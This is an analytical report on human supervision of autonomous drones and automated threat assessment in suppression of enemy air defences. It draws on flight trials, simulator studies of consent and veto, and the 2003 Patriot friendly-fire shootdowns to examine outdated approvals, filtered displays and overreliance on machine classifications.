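At 14:00, the wingman's camera gets its first clear view of the site and shows a building with an antenna and no launchers. The assessor's estimated probability that the site is a missile unit falls to 40%. The probabilities of a decoy and a civilian radar are now 25% each, and that of unknown equipment is 10%.

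The flight lead calls off the attack and reports the change. The mission commander withdraws the approval and sends the transports by another route. The new route then has to reach the wingman, or the assessor will keep ranking the radar as a danger to transports that are no longer coming.

Nobody in this scenario made a bad decision at 13:55, but the attack would still have been a mistake at 14:01. The mission commander could have prevented it only if the new estimate had been passed up the chain of command.

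Visser describes a similar division of work in an imaginary surveillance mission over the sea. One uncrewed aircraft reorders its own search, a crewed aircraft combines the reports, and a human commander weighs their reliability and the likely harm before recommending a strike. The strike crew then receive a target that machines found and a person validated. They should know whether that person examined the evidence or only accepted a label, because "validated" could mean either.

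### Approval of a filtered picture

Suppose the assessor filters the mission commander's display. It examines 40 contacts and shows six, and the commander approves attacks on five of them. Records will show a human decision behind every attack, but they may not show that the machine dismissed the other 34 contacts without human review. Those 34 might include a missile unit, or a civilian transmitter close enough to a proposed target to have made the commander hesitate.

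An autonomy scale that NASA engineers published in 2003 for crewed spacecraft, and that Kasapoğlu and colleagues reprint, shows how much filtering can vary. At level 4, the computer displays all the information and highlights what is relevant. At level 5, it displays only the information that has passed a filter, and at level 6 it also ranks that information by priority. At level 7, the user sees only a sign that the program is running. A commander might have to approve every attack at both level 4 and level 6, but at level 6 would choose only from what the computer had selected.

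Highlighting is safer than hiding, but it leaves all 40 contacts on a crowded display. A reasonable compromise would hide most low-scoring contacts, show how many are hidden, and let the commander open them. It would always show contacts near a proposed target, whatever their scores, because they are the most likely to change the decision.

Staff could also check a random sample of the hidden contacts. If the filter wrongly hides one of the 34, checking five gives staff about a 15% chance of finding it. If it makes one such mistake on each of ten missions, checking five each time gives them about an 80% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can reveal a poor filter over a campaign, but it will probably miss a given mistake on the day it happens.

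### Approvals that go out of date

The commander's approval in the valley had an expiry time and a condition. Without them, the wingman might still have had permission after its own assessor changed its estimate. An approval should therefore refer to the assessment it was based on, so that the system can compare the old estimate with the new one.

Cancelling the approval after every change would be impractical. An estimate that moves from 70% to 68% hardly matters, and an enemy who learned of such a strict rule could try to trigger repeated cancellations by causing small changes. The commander could instead name the changes that count, such as a change in the target's most likely identity, a civilian estimate above an agreed limit, or movement away from the approved place. A human should set these limits because they depend on a judgement about acceptable harm.

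In Visser's imaginary strike with poor communications, the pilots do something similar when they check, before releasing a weapon, that the machine's latest adjustments still fit the commander's intent and the limits from the briefing. The silence period has no such check. At the highest weapons level, the drone waits and then carries out the decision it announced, and Kasapoğlu and colleagues give no rule for an assessment that changes during the wait. A simple rule would be to restart the wait after any change the commander had named in advance.

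### Machines that act on each other's output

Kasapoğlu and colleagues' highest level of autonomy for radar lets a drone assess threats and order other drones in its group to engage them. The drone can also pass targets to friendly missile batteries on the ground.

As a safeguard, the design sets a separate autonomy level for each function, so full autonomy in general decision-making does not raise the limit on weapons. If the second drone's weapons are at level 3, it still needs the leader's approval to fire. But the leader receives that request from the second drone and may see only "missile unit, ready to attack", without the 30% uncertainty in the first drone's assessment.

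Errors can accumulate in such a chain. Suppose three programs each produce the right output 90% of the time when their input is right. The chance that all three are right is about 73%, but if the last program treats its input as certain, it will still report 90% confidence.

Machines can influence each other without exchanging orders. In Visser's surveillance mission, the first aircraft's choice of where to search determines much of the information the second has to combine. The commander may never learn of a ship that the first aircraft neglects. The machine has therefore already set priorities for the search, which is in tension with Visser's view that deciding what matters most is a human judgement. A human could set those priorities beforehand and let the machine apply them.

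Putting a person between every pair of machines would remove much of the benefit of speed. A person seems most valuable at the point where information is used to authorise an attack. Drones can share sensor data freely if each message includes its source, age, confidence and main alternative interpretations, but a drone should not be able to treat another drone's assessment as authorisation to attack.

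### Lost links and conflicting orders

The effect of a lost link depends on which link it is. If the flight lead loses contact with the mission commander, a person is still directing the wingman. In the valley, that lead could see the new estimate at 14:00 and call off the attack, since giving up a permission needs no approval. But the lead could not get permission to attack a different radar.

If the drone wingman loses contact with the flight lead, no person can interpret the order for it. Under Kasapoğlu and colleagues' rule, losing contact normally cancels weapon use, including jamming, until the link returns and the leader has issued new instructions. A lost link therefore has the same effect as an objection from the leader. The rule does not cover cases where the link works but the leader is too busy to answer.

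An old message may arrive after the commander has issued new instructions. Suppose the commander approves an attack at 13:55 and withdraws the approval at 14:02, but the drone receives only the first message, at 14:05. The drone should be able to tell from the timestamp that the approval is ten minutes old, and ask for confirmation.

Orders can conflict even when every link works. If the flight lead orders an attack and the mission commander orders a halt, the commander prevails by rank. Rank does not settle a conflict between a flight lead and a drone crew from different units. At the highest flying level in Kasapoğlu and colleagues' scheme, either the leader or the drone's pilot may take control in coordination with the other, but the level's definition does not specify who prevails if they fail to coordinate.

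If two people give a drone conflicting orders about an attack, it could follow the more restrictive order and tell both of them about the conflict. The same rule can be dangerous for jamming. If one pilot orders a drone to stop transmitting while another aircraft depends on its jamming for protection, that aircraft's crew may be killed if the drone obeys. Planners would have to settle such cases individually, perhaps by giving the protected aircraft's leader priority until that aircraft is clear.

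Handovers create another opportunity for conflict. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the US military services eventually want to pass control of their drones back and forth. A drone might then arrive with a permission to attack that its new leader did not grant and does not know about. Ending all such permissions at the handover would be safer, because the new leader would have to grant them again.

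### Three ways to arrange the team

The simplest arrangement is to fix the levels of autonomy before take-off. A wingman might gather sensor data by itself and share the jamming with the fighter, while the pilot confirms target information and controls the weapons. The division of tasks is clear, and the aircraft need to exchange few messages, which helps them stay silent. But planners have to foresee what each task will require, and the pilot depends on the wingman to complete its share.

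Kasapoğlu and colleagues offer a detailed version of this arrangement, with six levels for each of 11 functions. On one mission, a group of drones could operate at level 5 for flying and avoiding obstacles but no higher than level 3 for analysing images. The researchers are careful about weapons, but they rely on expert judgement and leave for later work how high the level for each function should be. Most of them work for Turkish Aerospace, an aircraft manufacturer.

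The scheme also has no separate function for threat assessment. Drones rank threats at level 2 for electronic warfare, and analyse them at level 4 for both radar and images. An air force that held image analysis at level 3 to keep people in charge of assessing threats could still get machine assessments through the radar. Anyone using the scheme to limit a machine assessor would have to check all three functions.

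In a second arrangement, mixed initiative, either the human or the machine can begin a task, depending on which is better placed to do so. The computer scientist James Allen and his colleagues described the idea in 1999. In its mildest form, the machine reports changes without being asked. In stronger forms, it opens a discussion about a task or negotiates over who should do it. A machine wingman close to a radar could offer to jam it, and the pilot could accept or carry on without the jamming.

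With mixed initiative, the pilot depends less on the wingman finishing a fixed list of tasks, but each offer to take on a task requires some of the pilot's attention. Giving a task to whoever is better placed to do it also ignores authority. The wingman nearest a radar may be best placed to attack it but lack permission to do so. A mixed-initiative system for suppression therefore needs a fixed limit on which tasks the machine may begin.

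The third arrangement starts from interdependence, meaning what each team member needs from the others. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues turned their criticism of levels of autonomy into a design method. They ask whether each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

For the radar in the valley, designers would ask how the mission commander learns of a new estimate, how the wingman learns of the new route, and how the flight lead stops an attack in progress. By asking these questions, they would probably discover the outdated approval before anybody flew a mission. This approach requires more design work and more communication between aircraft.

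Fixed levels look best against a small air defence that behaves as planners expected. The other two should cope better with many radars and sudden changes, because people and machines can adjust to each other during the mission. But a strong air defence is also likely to use heavy jamming, so the arrangements that rely most on communication may lose it.

Combining the three arrangements is more promising than using any one alone. Designers could use interdependence to work out which messages matter, let wingmen take the initiative with sensors, and fix the authority to attack in advance. If the link failed, the wingman would fall back on a short list of fixed permissions. This conclusion comes from reasoning, and experiments could test it by having crews fly the same simulated missions with each arrangement, against both simple and difficult air defences.

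### Trials of collaborative combat aircraft

Flight trials in 2025 and 2026 tested parts of a mixed chain of command. The US Navy held one in December 2025 over a range in California. According to Southern Maryland News Net, two BQM-177A jets, normally used as flying targets, flew under the control of Hivemind, a program made by Shield AI. A virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and ordered them to defend certain patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the jets responded as ordered.

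Only the two jets were physically in the air; their leader and opponents were simulated. The leader delegated the response to an intrusion, and the jets acted as subordinates. A Navy official said it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond its remote operator's sight. The task required little threat assessment, because an enemy aircraft inside a defended area is a threat almost by definition.

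The US Air Force's trials in July 2026 focused more on operating the aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada refuelled YFQ-44A drones, loaded them with inert air-to-air missiles and relaunched them. The drones also flew near crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios. The Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use these aircraft, led the trials. Its commander wanted to operate them outside a traditional test environment, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. The published accounts describe sorties and ground work in more detail than the division of authority in the air.

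Teamwork with crewed fighters came later. In September, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that real teaming trials were still ahead. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several of the drones in formation and carried out tactics against distant aircraft.

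Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat had by then flown in Valiant Shield, a large US-led exercise in the Pacific in June. Boeing said it worked with aircraft including the EA-18G, which jams radars, and the RC-135, which collects signals, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing’s MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield* (2026). Both would be useful in suppression, but Boeing described work on tactics and on operating together, and did not report a suppression task. A Boeing executive quoted in Novelly's *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise* (2026) called the exercise an important "first step".

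At the start of December 2026, the Air Force sent four of its own drones, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, to Emerald Flag in Florida, their first large exercise. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit had said in September that the exercise would be the first live test of the whole chain, and that the drones would join crewed fighters in an "offensive counter air" operation. Trevithick and Altman reported the drones' arrival on 3 December, before there were any results.

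The name of that operation could cover suppression, which US doctrine counts as a form of offensive counterair. But Bartlett did not mention suppression, and he said the drones' part would be small. He hoped crews would learn how far to trust the drones and whether the radio and the target-designation button worked. The button suggests that a person designates the target, though a passing remark is weak evidence of how the whole system divides authority.

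General Adrian Spain, head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, told CBS News' *AI in the military* that drones could already fly ahead and attack "a complex set of targets" on command. However, the training tasks in the broadcast were air-to-air, such as intercepting an enemy aircraft, and Spain's statement is compatible with people choosing every target in advance. Visser cites an earlier demonstration called Have Raider. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says the aircraft planned and carried out a strike by itself and reacted to changing threats. Such a strike is closer to suppression than an air patrol is, but a company's summary of its own demonstration cannot establish how well the aircraft would judge an unfamiliar radar.

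These trials are evidence that drones can fly in formation, follow a leader's orders and respond to simulated aircraft, skills that would carry over to suppression. They provide much less evidence about assessing threats on the ground, where a radar may be silent, a decoy or surrounded by civilian transmitters. They also barely test the exchange between commander and machine. A trial of that exchange would need decoys and harmless transmitters on the ground, and an assessment that changed after the mission commander had approved the attack.

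## Approval and veto in simulator experiments

Since the early 2000s, researchers have used simulators to study what happens when a machine proposes an action and a person has to respond. They put one person in charge of several simulated drones, vary how much the computer may do without approval, and measure how well the person and the drones perform together.

### Two comparisons of consent and veto

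Heath Ruff and colleagues ran two of the early studies, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise. In the first, published in 2002, participants supervised one, two or four drones under manual control, consent or veto. Consent produced the best performance and situational awareness, although participants did not always find it less work. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

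The second study, from 2004, compared consent and veto with two or four drones and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Ruff and colleagues then kept the number of drones at four and varied the time allowed for a veto. Performance was still similar under consent and veto, but shorter time limits lowered it and raised workload.

The second study is weak evidence that consent and veto are equally good, because participants in the veto condition usually carried out the announced action themselves before the computer could. It is better evidence that the time limit matters. An air force that chose veto and then shortened the warning from thirty seconds to ten could worsen performance without changing the official level of autonomy.

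Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the participants either did not evaluate the computer's proposals properly or did not trust them. A record of approvals would look the same in both cases, even though someone who distrusts the computer may be checking every proposal carefully.

### Twelve people and four armed drones

Mitchell and colleagues then ran their own experiment on a simulated mission that they described as suppression of enemy air defences. One person supervised four armed drones, which flew themselves. The operator had 30 minutes to get them to 19 targets on time, steer them around threat areas and bring them home. At each target, a drone had ten seconds to arm its weapon and then twenty seconds to fire. The drone circled over the target unless the operator or the computer gave the order.

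The plan changed whenever new targets or threat areas appeared, headquarters withdrew targets, or faults forced drones to return to base. Participants faced 7 of these changes in a low-tempo session and 13 in a high-tempo session, where two or three sometimes came within a minute. They also answered questions in a chat window, and slow answers were a sign that they had little attention to spare.

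The researchers tested four of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels:

| Level | Help from the computer | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A table of deadlines and arrival times | The operator |
| 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and advice on which attacks to delay | The operator |
| 6 | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing | The computer, unless the operator objected within up to 30 seconds |

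The experimenters left out level 5 (consent) because they considered it too similar to level 6 (veto). This is a serious gap for anyone choosing between the two, because a machine that needs consent does nothing if the operator stays silent, while one subject to veto goes ahead.

Ten men and two women took part. Nine were serving US Air Force officers or members of an officer training programme, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a military drone. Each person flew both tempos at a single level of automation, so each level had only three people.

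### Scores and wrong attacks

Scores averaged 734 out of a possible 1,000 and ranged from 122 to 1,000. At low tempo, scores did not differ significantly between the four levels. At high tempo, the veto group scored significantly better than the group that received recommendations (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time). The veto group also scored higher than the groups that had only a table or a timeline, but those differences were not significant and may be due to chance.

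The veto group also left its drones waiting the least and had the best ratings for awareness of current events. Those ratings are hard to separate from performance, because the researchers based them partly on missed targets and idle drones. The researchers had planned to use answers in the chat window as a second measure of awareness, but dropped them when the two measures disagreed.

Participants wrongly destroyed eight targets that headquarters had withdrawn from the mission, one at low tempo and seven at high tempo. The difference between tempos was significant, but the difference between levels of autonomy was not. The executive summary calls these targets "friendly" and reports that veto led to more attacks on them, which is a stronger claim than the detailed results support. The report's chart suggests more errors under manual control and veto than at the two middle levels, and the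 report's conclusion names manual control as the worst. The errors average only two per group, so one careless participant could change how the levels rank.

Participants attacked roughly 4% of withdrawn targets at low tempo and 19% at high tempo, even though a red message and a sound had announced each withdrawal. These percentages assume that each person had two chances to make this error at low tempo and three at high tempo, which is about what the scenarios offered, although the exact number depended on how the session went.

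People at the two ends of the scale probably made the error for different reasons. Mitchell and colleagues thought that the manual group had fallen into a routine of scanning and firing, with little time to react when headquarters cancelled a target. The veto group seemed content to let the computer fire. They correctly cancelled 13 attacks but used the veto box for only 5 of them. For the others, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Designers should therefore make sure that a change to the plan also stops an attack already counting down, since people under pressure may not use the veto box.

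The ranking also depends on how the researchers penalised mistakes. An operator lost 45 points for destroying a withdrawn target and earned the same number for destroying a medium-priority target of average difficulty, so one extra correct attack could cancel out a wrong one. Few commanders would accept that exchange if the wrong target were a friendly radar with a crew inside. The researchers judged that the plain timeline, rather than the level with the highest scores, probably offered the best balance of cost and performance, because the people who used it never did badly on any of the main measures.

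### Why the recommendations did not help

At high tempo, the people who received recommendations had the lowest scores, the longest waits and the poorest awareness ratings. This surprised the researchers, who had expected moderate help to keep people both informed and unhurried.

The software gave advice about scheduling. When it predicted that several drones would need attention at once, it faded the rest of the timeline and suggested asking headquarters to delay one of the attacks. A formula in the simulator determined the chance that headquarters would agree:

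P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the number of seconds between the request and the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance of success, one made five minutes ahead had 49%, and one made a minute ahead had 12%. Participants did not know the formula. They knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but they often kept asking until the last moment. Each reply took five seconds, during which the other drones went unattended.

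A granted request to delay one attack could also make the drone late for the next, so the software's advice sometimes removed one clash but created another. The software highlighted clashes up to 15 minutes away, which seems to have led people to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. The manual group could not easily see those distant clashes and asked for delays only when they were about to miss a deadline. Their scores held up better.

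The timeline also drew attention away from the map. Some participants at levels 2 and 4 flew drones straight through threat areas, or tried to fire when the drone was at the wrong target. Participants with only the table kept looking back and forth between the screens because they had to compare times.

These results don't show that a machine should fire subject to veto rather than recommend a shot, because the two groups had help with different jobs. The level 4 software helped with the schedule, while the level 6 software took over arming and firing. A fairer test would have the software recommend each shot to one group and, for the other, fire unless vetoed. Mitchell and colleagues warned that the poor result at level 4 might be specific to their design.

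Recommendations can work well when they fit the decision a person has to make. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports that correct advice made participants faster in Rovira's battlefield experiment. But people may struggle to judge a recommendation if they cannot see the reasons for it. Emily Roth and colleagues tested software that planned missions for teams of drones. They found that operators could understand the plans but not why the software had chosen them, so the operators could not tell how good a plan was or what would happen if they changed it.

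### How closely the task resembled suppression

The simulated mission had some of the pressures of real suppression. Several aircraft needed attention at once, attacks had to happen within narrow time limits, threats appeared without warning, and orders changed during the flight. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike, which the researchers thought helped make the simplified task as demanding as the real one.

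But nobody had to find or identify an air defence. The map showed every known target with its priority, and a drone could attack a target only from directly above. The threat areas were circles on the map, and there were no radar signals to interpret, no decoys and no civilian transmitters. No software estimated which contacts were dangerous.

The experiment therefore covered the last part of a suppression mission, where people apply a permission and carry out the attack, and left out classification and threat assessment. Its wrong attacks came from outdated permission, like the approval in the valley radar example, so they can't be used to estimate how often an operator would notice that the software had mistaken a civilian radar for a military one.

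### Labelling soldiers with four drones

A later experiment did test whether people notice wrong labels. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues gave participants a reconnaissance task in which four unarmed drones flew different routes and photographed soldiers. Each soldier had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. After five minutes, the participant chose the route with no enemies for a supply convoy.

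The drones took the photographs by themselves in every condition. What varied was the help with labels:

- In the manual condition, the participant chose every label.
- With advice, the software suggested a label, and the participant selected one from a menu.
- With consent, the software selected a label in advance, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- With after-the-fact correction, the software recorded the label, and the participant could change it later.

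The paper calls the last condition "veto", but it corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The software was about 92% reliable. On each mission the drones missed two soldiers, and in the three conditions with labelling help the software mislabelled two others. Participants knew the software would be wrong about one time in ten. Of the 49 people who completed the study, the researchers analysed data from 41, whose average age was 24. More than half had never used a drone. Everyone tried all four conditions, which makes the comparison much stronger than one based on three people per level.

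| Condition | Soldiers correctly labelled | Workload score | Stress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 |
| After-the-fact correction | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 |

Consent and after-the-fact correction were significantly better than manual control and advice on all three measures. Consent and correction did not differ significantly from each other, and advice was no better than manual control.

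The gap between advice and consent arose even though the software's labels were equally accurate in both. Consent spared people the small task of selecting the label themselves, which seems to have freed them to do other things. Several participants said that advice still felt like manual work because they had to check every picture anyway. A crew under pressure might therefore benefit more from a simpler way to respond than from slightly more accurate suggestions.

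Participants also left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected as higher levels of autonomy made labels easier to accept. They left the most uncorrected with after-the-fact correction. In that condition they also found the fewest of the soldiers that the drones had missed, even though they had less work to do.

The average score could improve even though people caught fewer mistakes, because the software was usually right. The paper counts 26 soldiers per mission, of whom the drones missed two and mislabelled two, so the software alone would have got 22 right, or about 85%. If the scores use the same count, people added about one correct label per mission with either consent or after-the-fact correction. That may be acceptable for mapping a road, but if each label led to an attack, the few remaining errors would matter far more than the average.

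The results for route choice differed slightly. Participants chose a route with enemies on it four times under manual control, never with advice, once with consent and twice with after-the-fact correction. Rebensky and colleagues saw this as support for the middle levels, which also fits Ruff's first study. They suggest that manual control gives people too much work and very high automation leaves them too little involved. The explanation is plausible, but seven wrong routes in 164 missions are too few to rank the four conditions with confidence.

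The good result for after-the-fact correction does not apply to weapons, because participants could change a label at any time before choosing the convoy's route, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike.

### Trust in the software

Rebensky and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in how much participants said they trusted the drones. Equal trust was arguably the right response, since the software's reliability did not change.

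They also counted how often participants took photographs by hand, assuming that people who trust a drone to find soldiers will leave it alone. Participants took the most photographs in the advice condition. The researchers suggest that the wording may have caused doubt, because the software "thinks" a soldier is an enemy in the advice condition but has "marked" him as one in the consent condition. However, the measure is ambiguous, because participants may take more photographs either because they distrust the drones or because they have more time to look at the video.

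The researchers had also removed six participants whose levels of trust or distrust were far from the average. This is a common way to keep outliers from distorting a result, but it is awkward in a study of trust. An air force would want to know about operators who accept everything or check everything, because either kind could end up in charge of armed drones.

Participants' opinions of the conditions differed more than their trust did. They rated consent the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, and advice the least effective, at 3.3. Some disliked after-the-fact correction because they wanted to confirm a label before the drone acted on it. Knowing this preference can help in designing a system that crews will accept, although people may prefer a condition in which they catch fewer errors. In this experiment, participants mostly gave higher ratings to the conditions in which they performed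 better, except that they rated advice below manual control even though they never chose a wrong route with it.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

All these experiments used at most four drones, but air forces would like one person to supervise more. The fan-out formula, which divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one, gives a first estimate. If each drone can manage alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the result is:

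100 / 20 + 1 = 6

Six drones would take up all of the operator's time, because each needs 20 seconds out of every 120. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research, including a study of air traffic controllers, which indicated that people should not spend more than 70% of their time on such interactions. Seventy per cent of six is 4.2, so the limit is four drones. Four would keep the operator busy 67% of the time, and a fifth would raise this to 83%.

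A busy operator needs spare time because drones do not ask for help in turn. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is:

wait = interaction time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the operator is busy. With interactions averaging 20 seconds, the wait is 40 seconds when u is 67% and 100 seconds when it is 83%. The model overstates the delay when there are only a few drones, because a drone already waiting makes no new requests. Even so, it shows why adding one aircraft can increase the wait much more than the workload.

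Requiring consent also takes time. If the operator needs another ten seconds per interaction to examine a proposed attack, each drone takes 30 seconds out of every 130, and the 70% ceiling allows three aircraft instead of four. An air force that wants real consent may therefore have to give each operator fewer aircraft. An operator who still has four may save time by approving proposals without examining them.

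In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, queues were the smallest source of delay. In an average session, drones waited about 35 seconds in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them. They waited another 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. This last delay made up 63% of all waiting at low tempo and 72% at high tempo.

Sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.89. This is partly because of how the two were measured, since missing a target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting. Still, the correlation is a reason to doubt the estimate of four aircraft. If each drone in the example also waited 30 seconds before the operator noticed it, the formula would give three aircraft even without the 70% ceiling.

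The researchers concluded that one person will always be limited in how many vehicles they can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles, because the person has to keep track of events. This is reasonable, but an experiment with four drones cannot show where the limit lies. The limit also depends heavily on the task. In another study they mention, naval personnel managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk missiles, which needed no help with flying.

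Some overloaded participants in the four-drone experiment concentrated on fewer drones. One of them left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, so that it missed its three remaining targets, but did reasonably well with the others. Another participant tried to control all four and did badly with all of them until he gave up on one. Giving up a drone may be sensible if the drones work separately. In suppression, however, the neglected drone might be jamming a radar that threatens the other aircraft.

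One way to prevent overload is to slow the mission down. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell measured physical signs of workload in people identifying targets for a simulated armed drone, and slowed the drone when the workload became too heavy. Participants hit more targets and missed fewer chances to release a weapon. Mitchell and colleagues objected that drones on timed missions often cannot slow down. Slowing down near air defences could also leave a drone exposed for longer.

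### From the laboratory to a crew

Few participants resembled the people who would supervise armed drones in war. In the 2005 study, the participants with military experience had 90 to 120 minutes of training, and the researchers acknowledged that experts might produce different results. In the later study, people typically spent about ten minutes on a slideshow and then flew a three-minute practice mission. Experienced crews would probably handle the controls better and miss fewer changes of plan.

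Experience could make overreliance worse, however. The reconnaissance missions lasted five minutes, and those with labelling help contained four machine errors, or one every 75 seconds on average. A crew might fly for hours without seeing an error and stop looking for them, as participants seem to have done with the more reliable software in Rovira's experiment. The short experiments may therefore underestimate how many errors people would miss on long missions with more reliable software.

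The stakes were also low for participants. Mitchell and colleagues paid them $10 an hour and offered a $50 prize for the best performance. In war, an operator might be more careful for fear of killing the wrong people, but might also approve an attack more quickly for fear of losing an aircraft. Neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

This distance from real operations is common in the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. The review found that most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited real-world application.

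The machines in these experiments were simpler than those air forces now hope to use. In the reconnaissance task, the experimenters decided in advance how many mistakes the software would make, and varied which drones made them so that no drone was consistently worse. In the 2005 experiment, the firing software followed fixed rules. A learning-based wingman could be reliable for weeks and then make many similar mistakes after the enemy changes its equipment or the developers update the software. Its crew might keep trusting it because of a record that no longer applies.

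## Patriot in 2003 and the limits of human supervision

In the 1991 Gulf War, US Army crews used the Patriot air defence system's automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Army came away confident that it worked. That was partly why crews trusted Patriot in 2003. Over eleven days of that year's invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

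A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watch the screens. A command centre coordinates the batteries of a battalion. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system needs an operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. The crews were defending against air attack, but their job resembled supervising an armed drone, because software classified each contact and they had to decide quickly whether to trust the classification.

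### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged the contact's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers coded signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. They got no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

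*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, reports that Patriot's software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly. The definition covered the many types in use worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado fitted it. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

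The crew had little to check the symbol against because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit worked largely on its own. The computer had no extra authority, but the crew's isolation made them depend on it more.

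The identification check failed at both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The software treated the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also sends no reply.

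US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the contributory factors because they did not adequately protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

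### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

On Monday 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM and damaged the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's statement the next day. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, an official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

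The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, wrote that the aircraft had fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The Air Force also insisted that the pilot did not know the battery was a Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign.

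The warning that a missile radar had locked on was accurate, but the radar was mistaken for an Iraqi one. If the pilot's equipment had clearly identified a Patriot, that would have shown the radar wasn't Iraqi, because Iraq had no Patriots.

The radar may still have been dangerous. A Patriot had killed two allied airmen the day before, and the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that this battery was preparing to fire. Lambeth wrote that many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile. A machine threat assessor could therefore have correctly rated the radar a serious danger to the F-16, but attacking it still meant attacking Americans. Other pilots took evasive action when Patriot radars locked on to them, and called warning aircraft to get the lock broken. An assessor should report identity and danger separately, so that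 a pilot can see when to call instead of shooting.

Suppression crews have also fired on warnings supported by even less evidence. In November 1996, F-16 pilots patrolling southern Iraq launched anti-radiation missiles in two incidents after their instruments indicated that Iraqi radars were illuminating them. Pentagon spokesmen later said analysis of the first incident did not support the initial indications of radar activity, according to DVIDS's *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*. The pilots had followed the rules of engagement, and a human had decided on each launch.

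### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier past Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's investigation. A battery mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the soldiers more confident that the other reports were right.

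In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Keeping the launchers on standby had, in effect, meant that they could not fire without human consent. Bringing them to ready left the operators with only a veto, when a supposed missile was already on the screen.

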